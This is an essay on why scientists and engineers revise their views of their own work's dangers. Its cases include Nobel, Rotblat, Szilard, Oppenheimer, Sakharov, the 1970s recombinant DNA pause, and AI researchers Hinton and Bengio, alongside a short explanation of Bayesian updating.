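# Why technologists change their minds about the dangers of their own work

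## What does it mean to change one's mind about the danger of one's own work?

Scientists and engineers sometimes change their minds about how dangerous their own work is. Physicists who had helped to build the atomic bomb later campaigned to restrain it. Biologists have halted experiments they had designed themselves. Since 2023, some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that the systems their methods made possible could escape human control. A few people now think their field is safer than they once feared.

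Such changes get attention because technologists know the technology firsthand and seem to have little to gain from warning against their own inventions. But the record is less clear than the famous stories suggest, and much of what looks like a change of mind is actually something else, such as a change of job or remorse.

A technologist's *risk belief* is what they think about how likely, severe and near a harm is. A *reversal* is a documented change in a technologist's risk belief about their own work, in either direction. Beliefs about likelihood, severity and nearness can change separately. The Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument about loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system) for years without being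 alarmed, because he thought it would matter only in the distant future. Risk beliefs also depend on which harm is in question. Nineteenth-century explosives could kill the workers who carried them or the soldiers they were used against, and an invention could reduce one of those dangers without reducing the other.

### Five things that can change

When a technologist seems to turn against a piece of work, at least five things may have changed, and each can change without the rest:

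- the risk belief itself
- the sense of responsibility, meaning how far the person feels answerable for the harm
- the policy the person favours, for instance a pause, a licensing scheme or no regulation of research at all
- what the person says in public
- whether the person goes on with the work

Outsiders can only infer people's beliefs from what they say and do, and they often get them wrong. Ascanio Sobrero, the Italian chemist who discovered nitroglycerin in the 1840s, is an example. *Between Research and Responsibility* (Sachs, 2024) describes an early test in which a heated drop exploded and scarred his face for life. Sobrero judged the liquid too destructive and volatile for practical use, feared what would happen if anyone sold it, and kept the discovery secret for more than a year. He published in 1847, after other chemists' work on guncotton, a related explosive, had made the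 secret impossible to keep. Later, after nitroglycerin explosions had killed many people, he told the University of Turin that he was "almost ashamed to admit to be its discoverer".

Sobrero had thought nitroglycerin dangerous from the start, although that sentence, taken alone, suggests he changed his mind. The deaths gave him a reason for shame and perhaps confirmed his view, but they did not reverse it. His decision to publish is just as poor a guide to what he believed, since he still feared the substance when he made it public.

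Resignations mislead in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in May 2023. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and he added that the company had behaved very responsibly. Leaving changed what he was free to say. The evidence that his belief about the risk had changed comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by Pringle (2023) in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Hinton also voiced regret, and Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." That excuse, if true, reduces his responsibility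 for the danger to almost nothing, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller.

Technologists can also change their minds about policy without changing their estimate of the danger. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed about how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at 10%. Szilard recalled, in a passage Bengio quotes, that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take "all the necessary precautions". Two people could agree on the 10% and still disagree in this way, because caution in what a scientist claims differs from caution in what a government prepares for. Bengio credits this distinction to Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance. So a technologist who starts calling for regulation may have changed only his or her idea of what caution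 requires.

### What counts as evidence of a reversal

Showing that someone changed their mind requires evidence of what they believed about the risk at two dates, and the earlier belief is usually harder to establish. Letters, diaries and papers from the time are the best sources because the writer did not yet know how things would turn out, though a letter writer may want to please the recipient. Sworn testimony is next best. A witness who lies risks prosecution, and hostile questioners can probe the answers, but hearings tend to take place years after the events, and the witness often has a career at stake. Memoirs and late interviews are less reliable, since people who know the outcome tend to remember having foreseen it, and a conversion makes a better story if it has a single dramatic cause. Press reports are the least reliable, because a reporter picks a few sentences from a long conversation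 and an editor may then write a headline that overstates them.

This order is only a default. For example, a verbatim newspaper interview from 1945 is better evidence of what a physicist thought that year than the physicist's memoir from 1975.

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a web page headed "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Bengio writes that he never made that statement, "not to the BBC nor to any other media". He remembers saying that the situation is "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially for someone who has built a career and an identity around doing something useful and good. But Pringle, writing about the BBC interview on the same day, quotes him using nearly the same opening words and then saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going".

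The two versions conflict, and Pringle's article is not independent evidence because she was relaying the BBC's interview. Perhaps Bengio used the phrase in passing and rejects only the headline's claim that he felt lost *over his life's work*, or perhaps he never used it. A recording would settle the matter. The answer hardly matters for the history of his beliefs about risk, since both versions describe distress about purpose and identity, and neither shows how probable he thought a catastrophe was or how soon he expected one.

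The story about Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, has had much longer to become fixed. In the usual version, Nobel's brother Ludvig died in 1888, and a French newspaper confused the two men and printed an obituary of Alfred headed "The merchant of death is dead". Nobel read it, was horrified by the reputation he would leave, and gave his fortune to the prizes named after him.

The documentation for this is thin. Sachs traces the story to two biographies, one by Nicholas Halasz, published in 1959, seventy-one years after the supposed event, and one by Kenne Fant, published in 1991. Historians have yet to find an original copy of the "merchant of death" obituary, as Andrews (2016) also reports in *Did a Premature Obituary Inspire the Nobel Prize?*, and Nobel never publicly explained his motives. *Le Figaro* did publish a premature notice describing Nobel as a man who could not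 "very easily pass for a benefactor of humanity", which is rude but much milder than the legendary headline. Sachs concludes that the story is most likely a fabrication. That seems right about the headline and the dramatic conversion, but a little too strong about the rest, because the mistaken obituary was real and nobody knows how Nobel reacted to it.

Documents from Nobel's lifetime suggest a slower change. In January 1893 he wrote to Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian peace campaigner and longtime correspondent, about founding a peace prize. The Nobel Prize organisation reproduces the letter on its page *Bertha von Suttner*. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, he proposed a prize every five years for thirty years, after which the world would fall back into barbarism if nobody had reformed the international system. His will of March 1893 included money for a peace society in Vienna,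 and his final will followed in November 1895. The letter came nearly five years after the obituary, and Suttner was pressing her cause on him for much of that time. The Nobel Peace Center's *Alfred Nobel* treats the guilt story as rumour and credits Suttner instead. Peter Nobel (2001), a descendant of Ludvig, is more careful, writing in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* that the bad-conscience motive is "not supported by evidence" and that we therefore do not know whether it is correct.

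Another problem with using Nobel as a model of the repentant inventor is that his risk belief may never have changed. In 1887 he applied for a patent on ballistite, a nearly smokeless powder for military use. In 1894, the year after his letter about the prize, he bought the Bofors gun factory. He held that sufficiently terrible weapons would frighten nations out of fighting, and told Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. The origin of that much-quoted remark is uncertain, since Andrews places it in a letter of 1890 and Peter Nobel in a conversation at Zurich in 1892. But he repeated the underlying view often enough in his letters that there is little doubt he held it. He could therefore pay for peace congresses and still believe that his explosives helped to prevent war.

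### How far evidence should move a belief

Where the record does show a reversal, one can still ask whether the evidence justified it. Probability theory addresses this with Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a technology is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. The technology then fails a safety test that it would be three times as likely to fail if it were dangerous as if it were not. The three is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the original odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 3 to 19, or about a 14% chance that the technology is dangerous.

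new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/19 × 3 = 3/19

Odds of 3 to 19 are a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 technologies like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. If 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones fail the test, there will be 30 dangerous failures and 190 harmless ones, so about 14% of the failures (30 out of 220) will be dangerous. Danger remains improbable after a failed test because harmless technologies are so much more common that they still account for most of the failures. People often expect danger to be probable when the evidence favours it by three to one, as it does here.

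A colleague who started at 50% goes to 75% on the same test result, and one who started at 0.1% goes to about 0.3%. All three have followed the rule and still disagree, so someone who stays calm after seeing new evidence isn't necessarily stubborn. To go from 5% to 50% in one step, the engineer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Evidence three times as probable if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous would lower the 5% to a little under 2%.

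Independent pieces of evidence can add up quickly. Three such findings, each with a ratio of three, would raise the engineer's estimate from 5% to about 59%. But three newspaper articles that all draw on one interview count as one piece of evidence. Evidence with a ratio of one should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. An example is the retirement of a researcher who would have retired this year whatever he or she thought of the technology.

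The rule cannot supply the ratio. An engineer can look up how often safe and unsafe products have failed a safety test with a long history. AI systems more capable than people have no such history, as Bengio points out, and nobody can collect the statistics in advance. Much of the disagreement between experts is over whether, and how strongly, a given observation bears on the danger, and any percentages they offer are judgements.

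### Who gets remembered

The cases that reach the public are also subject to a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases we see are not a fair sample of the whole. Imagine that a hundred engineers study the same test result. Ten become more worried, ten become less worried and eighty do not change their minds. If reporters interview only the ten who became more worried, their readers will conclude that the result frightened everyone who understood it, even though the group as a whole became no more worried.

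Pringle's article initially overstates how many of the "godfathers of AI" changed their minds. Journalists use that name for Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Pringle opens by saying that the group has turned to warning the industry to slow down. Later in the article, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects any delay to research, and Pringle notes that his position seems not to have changed in four years. Only two of the three had changed their minds, and the three were a sample chosen for their fame.

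Explaining why people change their minds requires a comparison group that includes people who saw the same evidence and kept their views, and people who became less worried. If those who kept their views had the same information as those who changed them, the information cannot be the whole explanation, and one has to look at what each person believed at the start or stood to lose. The comparison group is imperfect, because anyone who changed their mind but said nothing about it looks, from outside, like someone who never did.

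Sobrero and Nobel responded differently to the same danger. Both had worked in the Paris laboratory of the chemist Théophile Pelouze, and both knew from experience how dangerous nitroglycerin was. Sobrero decided that it was too dangerous to use long before 1864, when an explosion at Nobel's factory killed Nobel's brother Emil. Nobel was barred from experimenting inside the city, so he moved his work to a barge on a lake and kept looking for a way to make nitroglycerin safer, as Sachs recounts. He found one by mixing the liquid with kieselguhr, an absorbent earth, to make dynamite, which workers could carry and store without accidentally setting it off. Nobel's decision to continue turned out to be reasonable with respect to accidental explosions, the harm that Sobrero was ashamed of.

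## What changed the minds of nuclear weapons scientists?

Nobel could make nitroglycerin safer for the people who handled it, but the physicists who built nuclear weapons could not remove the harm that troubled them, because the weapons were designed to cause it. Most of them agreed about what one bomb would do to a city, but they disagreed about whether anyone needed the bomb, who would use it and how other governments would respond. Most of their changes of mind concerned those questions.

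General Leslie Groves led the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs, and Arthur Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Many of the scientists had fled Europe and joined because they feared Germany would get a bomb first.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

In February 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he tried to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make weapons. After Germany overran Poland, he decided that the only way to stop Hitler from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He began experiments in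 Liverpool late in 1939 and reached Los Alamos early in 1944.

Rotblat's doubts started when he arrived. He saw how much effort the Americans needed, even with their industry undamaged, and concluded that Germany would probably lose the war before it could build a bomb. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was staying and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat calls this "a disagreeable shock", since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany.

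Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British team, told Rotblat of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb. A few days later Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers responded with a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily, but the intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was going, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He moved into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

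Rotblat played down Groves's remark in emails to a contributor to The New York Review of Books, who reported in 2005 that the news about Germany had decided the matter. Readers of the essay could easily conclude that the remark drove him out, but he left about eight months after the dinner. He had come to think a German bomb, the danger that had justified his work, was less likely, but he did not think the bomb itself was more destructive than before.

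Rotblat published his account forty years after the event, and it is incomplete. He warned that he had omitted "extraneous personal elements" which might be important. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, also relays an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British had their own reasons to want him gone. They were quarrelling with Groves over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown may be right about Chadwick's motives, which would help to explain why Rotblat could leave so quickly, but they do not explain why he asked to leave.

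The reason Rotblat's colleagues most often gave him for staying on the project was curiosity about whether their calculations were correct. These scientists thought any debate could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

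That is a harsh judgement from a man who had left, but some who stayed said similar things. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that Richard Feynman, when asked late in life about his part in the project, replied ruefully that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his staff never worked harder than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. Some of them may not have known in December 1944 what Rotblat knew, because Groves tried to limit the news. But they all knew about Germany's surrender in May 1945, and nearly all of them kept working on the bomb.

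### Leo Szilard and the Chicago petition

Leo Szilard had done as much as anyone to get the Manhattan Project started. He wrote most of the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. Szilard recalled in his taped reminiscences that in the spring of 1945 he began to ask why the work should continue. With the war against Germany won, he said, "it was not clear what we were working for".

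Szilard's opposition to using the bomb grew out of an old worry, even though he had earlier urged building it. The evidence comes from an attempt to incriminate him, documented in Groves and Lindemann (1945), *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Hoping to catch a breach of secrecy, Groves asked Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in 1943. Lindemann replied that Szilard had mostly talked about how to prevent an arms race. He added that before the war, in Oxford, Szilard had proposed that scientists agree among themselves never to use chain reactions for killing. Lindemann had not taken any of this very seriously and had no reason to make Szilard look farsighted. Szilard seems to have feared both a German bomb and an arms race all along, and after Germany fell he had only the arms race left to fear.

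In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing that atomic bombs might leave the United States less safe. He warned that an enemy could smuggle bombs in along the coast, hide them in cities and set them off later. Roosevelt died before he could read it. President Truman's office sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb might make Russia "more manageable" and had heard from Groves that Russia had no uranium. Szilard answered that Russia almost certainly had low-grade ore, which would be enough. He had rarely been as depressed as he was when he left.

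In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck argued, largely on practical grounds, that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder. Szilard then circulated a petition that asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in the current phase of the war. In a covering letter of 4 July, he told colleagues that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations", and that they could protest at far less risk than the Germans whom everyone blamed for keeping silent. Fifty-nine people signed this first version, but few were chemists. The chemists Szilard spoke to told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it.

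Szilard then wrote a milder version. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945) allows for use of the bomb if Japan has been told the surrender terms and has refused them. Seventy people signed it, about eighteen of whom worked in chemistry. Some people who would not sign the absolute version could accept a conditional one, although nothing they knew about the bomb had changed.

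Truman never saw the petition. Groves held it until 1 August, when the president was abroad. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. Szilard never worked on weapons again.

In the same month, Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory under Compton, polled its staff. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

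| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
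| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have read these figures in opposite ways. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) points out that 87% accepted some military use, while 72% wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, but the most popular option was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty island or a naval base with a town around it. Compton told Washington that he preferred this option too. He also sat on the panel of scientists that had advised in June that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

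Without an earlier poll, nobody can tell how many of the 150 had changed their minds. But the spread of votes is still informative, because they worked in the same laboratory and knew roughly the same physics.

Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist at Los Alamos and a friend of Szilard's, agreed with him about the danger but would not sign his petition. "The things we are working on are so terrible", he wrote in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945), that no amount of protest "will save our souls". He said he would quit if Szilard convinced him, but he did not believe anyone could outlaw any particular weapon. He thought the only hope was to abolish war, and that using the bomb in combat might help by showing people that the next war would be fatal.

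Teller later gave a different account, telling the Academy of Achievement in an interview that he had taken Szilard's proposal to Oppenheimer, who said no, and that he was sorry he had followed this advice. He may well have consulted Oppenheimer, but the 1945 letter contains several arguments of Teller's own. In his memoirs, quoted in *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein 2012), he also withdrew the word "terrible", writing that releasing the bomb's power had been "our job as scientists". He attributed that change partly to learning how far the Soviet bomb project had got.

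### Robert Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The bombs dropped on Japan got their energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists in the 1940s called the "super", uses such a bomb to ignite a second reaction that fuses light atoms. Designers can make the explosion larger by adding fuel, which is cheap. Oppenheimer supported research on the super from 1942. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, Teller and others demanded a crash programme to build it, and the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, what to do.

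The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously declined to endorse the hydrogen bomb programme. Its members expected the weapon to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, too powerful to use on a military target without killing vast numbers of civilians. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to link an American renunciation to a Soviet one.

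Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The design Teller favoured at the time looked unlikely to work. In early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, which uses radiation from the first explosion to compress the fusion fuel before it ignites. Oppenheimer then stopped opposing the bomb. In Web of Stories' *November 1, 1952*, the physicist John Wheeler remembers describing his team's unfinished calculations at a meeting with Oppenheimer when a colleague passed a roll of computer output through the window. Wheeler stuck it to the blackboard. It showed the fusion burn spreading through the fuel, and by his account Oppenheimer changed his mind on the spot.

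Oppenheimer explained his change of mind about the hydrogen bomb in 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints much of the transcript. Oppenheimer testified that the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, whereas the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said this left the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb. Elsewhere in the hearing he said that, in general, people who find something "technically sweet" build it first and argue about its use afterwards.

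Oppenheimer gave this testimony under oath, but he had a motive for stressing the engineering. The lawyer questioning him was trying to show that his opposition came from sympathy with the Soviet Union, and technical doubt was the most innocent reason he could offer. Documents from 1949 are better evidence, and they show that feasibility cannot have been the whole reason he opposed the super. His committee gave a determined effort "a better than even chance" of success within five years. On 21 October, nine days before the committee's report, he wrote to James Conant, another member, that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work or could reach a target "except by ox cart". But he also wrote that the technical problem was not what really concerned him. He thought it would be "folly" to oppose research on the weapon, but he was worried that Congress and the military had seized on it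 "as the way to save the country and the peace".

Moral objections explain the change in 1951 even less well. Someone who opposed the hydrogen bomb because it would kill so many people should have opposed it more strongly once it looked practical. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, asked Oppenheimer whether this had happened to him, and he answered, "I think it is the opposite of true." Oppenheimer did have moral feelings about these weapons, and said he had "terrible" scruples about the dead of Hiroshima. But he had helped to choose the target, and he testified that he would have built the hydrogen bomb during the war if he had known how.

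The political explanation fits 1949 best. Oppenheimer hoped that American restraint would make a Soviet hydrogen bomb less likely, and he wanted the country to rely less on nuclear weapons. By the spring of 1951, Truman had ordered the work to go ahead and the United States was fighting in Korea, so restraint was no longer an option. A design that worked for Americans would presumably work for Russians too. The breakthrough therefore removed Oppenheimer's technical argument when his political one was already weak, and it is hard to say how much each change contributed to his shift. He changed his policy but continued to regard the super as a "dreadful weapon", and his estimate of the danger probably rose.

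Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was held against him even though he had dropped it. The government suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a hearing.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, took nearly the same route. In October 1949, Oppenheimer told Conant that Bethe was considering a full-time return to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe's friend Victor Weisskopf talked him out of it, convincing him that even the winners of a hydrogen-bomb war would lose the world they were fighting to preserve. In 1950 Bethe argued publicly against the weapon. He had hoped it would prove impossible, but after the 1951 breakthrough he went to Los Alamos to help build it, reasoning that if Americans could make the bomb, so could the Soviets. He was still uneasy about his work on it in 1954, and in 1995 he called on scientists everywhere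 to stop developing nuclear weapons.

Teller had wanted the hydrogen bomb since 1942, although nobody knew how to make one until 1951. Unfavorable calculations had not discouraged him, so the new design did not change his mind. His reasons had little to do with physics. He had told Szilard that no agreement could keep a decisive weapon out of a war, and in October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". Bethe and Oppenheimer understood the calculations as well as Teller did, but in 1949 they thought American restraint might influence Stalin, and Teller did not.

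### Andrei Sakharov counts the dead

Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, believed much as Rotblat had in 1939 that peace depended on each side being able to retaliate, and he worked on the bomb with conviction from 1948. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, later asked him for an article on the "clean" bomb, which American scientists were promoting as a weapon with little of the usual fallout. The request suited Soviet propaganda, but working on the article, published in 1958 as *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, turned Sakharov against his own country's tests as well.

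Even a clean bomb releases neutrons. Nitrogen in the air absorbs them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years and enters every living thing. Sakharov estimated that the carbon-14 from a one-megaton explosion, equal to a million tons of TNT, would expose each person to a total of about 0.00075 roentgen over the whole time it takes to decay. That is roughly the dose people receive from natural sources in three days. He put the risk of a fatal cancer, serious hereditary disease or similar harm at about 3 in 10,000 per roentgen, and he assumed a future world population of 30 billion.

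victims per megaton = 30 billion × 0.00075 × 0.0003 ≈ 6,750

Sakharov estimated that carbon-14 would cause 6,600 deaths per megaton. Including other radioactive products raised the total to about 10,000. Tests by then had totaled about 50 megatons, so by this estimate they would eventually kill half a million people.

The result depends on the assumption that there is no threshold dose below which radiation is harmless. If risk is proportional to dose, a minute risk spread over billions of people still produces thousands of deaths, but the total falls almost to zero if the body can repair all the damage from very small doses. Sakharov argued that a single particle of radiation can alter a gene. This is a good reason to expect some hereditary damage at any dose, but a weaker reason to expect cancer. Radiation agencies still use the assumption to set safety limits. Nobody can check the assumption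 by counting victims, because a few thousand deaths over several millennia would be undetectable among the billions from other causes. The result also depends on the assumed population, since 10 billion people instead of 30 billion would mean a third as many victims.

Sakharov thought people were responsible for the deaths their nuclear tests caused, even those far in the future. He wrote that future victims could not defend themselves and that no one could ever prove in court which deaths the tests had caused.

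For ten years Sakharov took his case to the people in charge. In 1958 he persuaded Kurchatov to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold off further tests, but Khrushchev refused. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing against resuming tests, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work and helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, the largest ever tested. By his own estimate of the harm from carbon-14, that explosion would kill more than 300,000 people. The next year he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought needlessly duplicated another. In his memoirs he called the test a terrible crime that he could do nothing to prevent.

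His one success came in 1963, when he urged his minister to revive the idea of a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union signed such a treaty with the United States and Britain that summer. But when he wrote to the leadership in 1967 in favour of limits on missile defences, officials would not let him publish his arguments. In 1968 he let his essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom* circulate in typescript, and newspapers abroad printed it. The essay went beyond fallout and linked the danger of nuclear war to censorship and to governments that nobody could criticise. The authorities barred him from secret work, and in 1980 they banished him to the city of Gorky for almost seven years.

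### Facts about the weapon and facts about its owners

Facts about the weapon itself changed minds in opposite directions. Sakharov's fallout estimate made him want to stop testing, while the 1951 hydrogen-bomb design made a critic of the weapon willing to build it. The end of the German programme removed the bomb's purpose for Rotblat and Szilard, who had accepted it only as an answer to a German one. Groves's dinner remark, Byrnes's plans for managing Russia and Khrushchev's rebuke each made it harder for scientists to trust that the people in charge of the bomb shared their aims, though none of the three can be shown to have changed a mind by itself.

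Scientists were often the last to learn what officials planned to do with the bomb. Byers quotes the minutes of a May 1943 policy meeting at which officials already favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from one that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves noted that Germany's defeat would end the race to build the bomb but not the need to continue the work. Scientists who were building the bomb to deter Hitler had therefore misunderstood their employers' intentions, possibly for two years.

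Their training also helped them less with these questions. Sakharov was an expert on how neutrons react with nitrogen, but had no special knowledge of how Khrushchev would treat a test ban. Oppenheimer recalled that his panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" when officials asked it in 1945 whether to use the bomb. He said the panel replied that being scientists gave its members no special competence to decide. Szilard thought scientists had to speak anyway, because the public did not know the bomb existed and so could not form an opinion about it.

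## What made biologists halt their own experiments, and when did they resume?

Biologists have sometimes stopped earlier than the physicists who built the atomic bomb, and in public. The physicists worked in secret, and most of their doubts came when the work was well advanced. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In 2017 Kevin Esvelt, who had helped to invent a way of spreading engineered genes through wild populations, said that one of the uses he had suggested for it was a mistake. In December 2024 researchers who had worked towards mirror life (cells built from mirror-image molecules) asked everyone not to build it.

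None of these biologists was reacting to an accident. The recombinant DNA pause lasted about seven months, and most of the restrictions that replaced it were gone by 1980. Esvelt kept working on gene drives but changed their design. The call not to create mirror life still stands.

### Paul Berg's postponed experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry tumour genes into people. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned to object. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant but backed away from putting the DNA into the bacterium. He carried on with the rest of the project,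 and in 1972 his team joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA, the first man-made hybrid of its kind.

Berg told *Discover* that he "couldn't know if the experiment we were doing was 100 percent safe", but he had not concluded that it was dangerous. The limited evidence on SV40 was fairly reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and experts at a meeting Berg organised in January 1973 saw no sign of a change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received them. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Andrew Lewis, a virologist who had pressed for precautions with hybrid viruses, left the meeting less concerned about laboratory viruses causing cancer.

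Later that year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California found a much easier way to join DNA and copy it in *E. coli*. Berg said it "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began phoning him for materials, describing what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not thought about the danger at all. He had learned nothing new about the virus, but he worried more because more people could now do such experiments.

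The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and in July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. Not all the signers shared Berg's reasons. According to one account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen feared that a committee of tumour-virus researchers would restrict his work on plasmids, and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then asked him to sign.

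About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, argued for making the research safer by using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers explained who would be liable for an accident. "They put the fear of God into the audience", Berg recalled. The next morning nearly everyone backed a provisional statement that allowed most experiments, required stricter precautions for riskier ones, and ruled out some altogether.

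The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules a day later and issued full guidelines in June 1976. Some scientists still could not resume work in their own labs because the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month halt that summer. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes how Thomas Maniatis of Harvard moved his work to Cold Spring Harbor.

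### The evidence that lowered concern

Most of these experiments used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. It had lived in laboratories ever since and had become poorly suited to the human gut. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, tested what happened when people swallowed it, and at Asilomar they presented evidence that it was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. But experts did not dismiss the fear that K-12 could become an epidemic germ until 1977, after a meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts.

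One reason for the delay was that few people at Asilomar could judge the evidence. Molecular biologists had invented the technique, but assessing the danger they feared required expertise in infectious disease. Anderson, who later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad", asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience.

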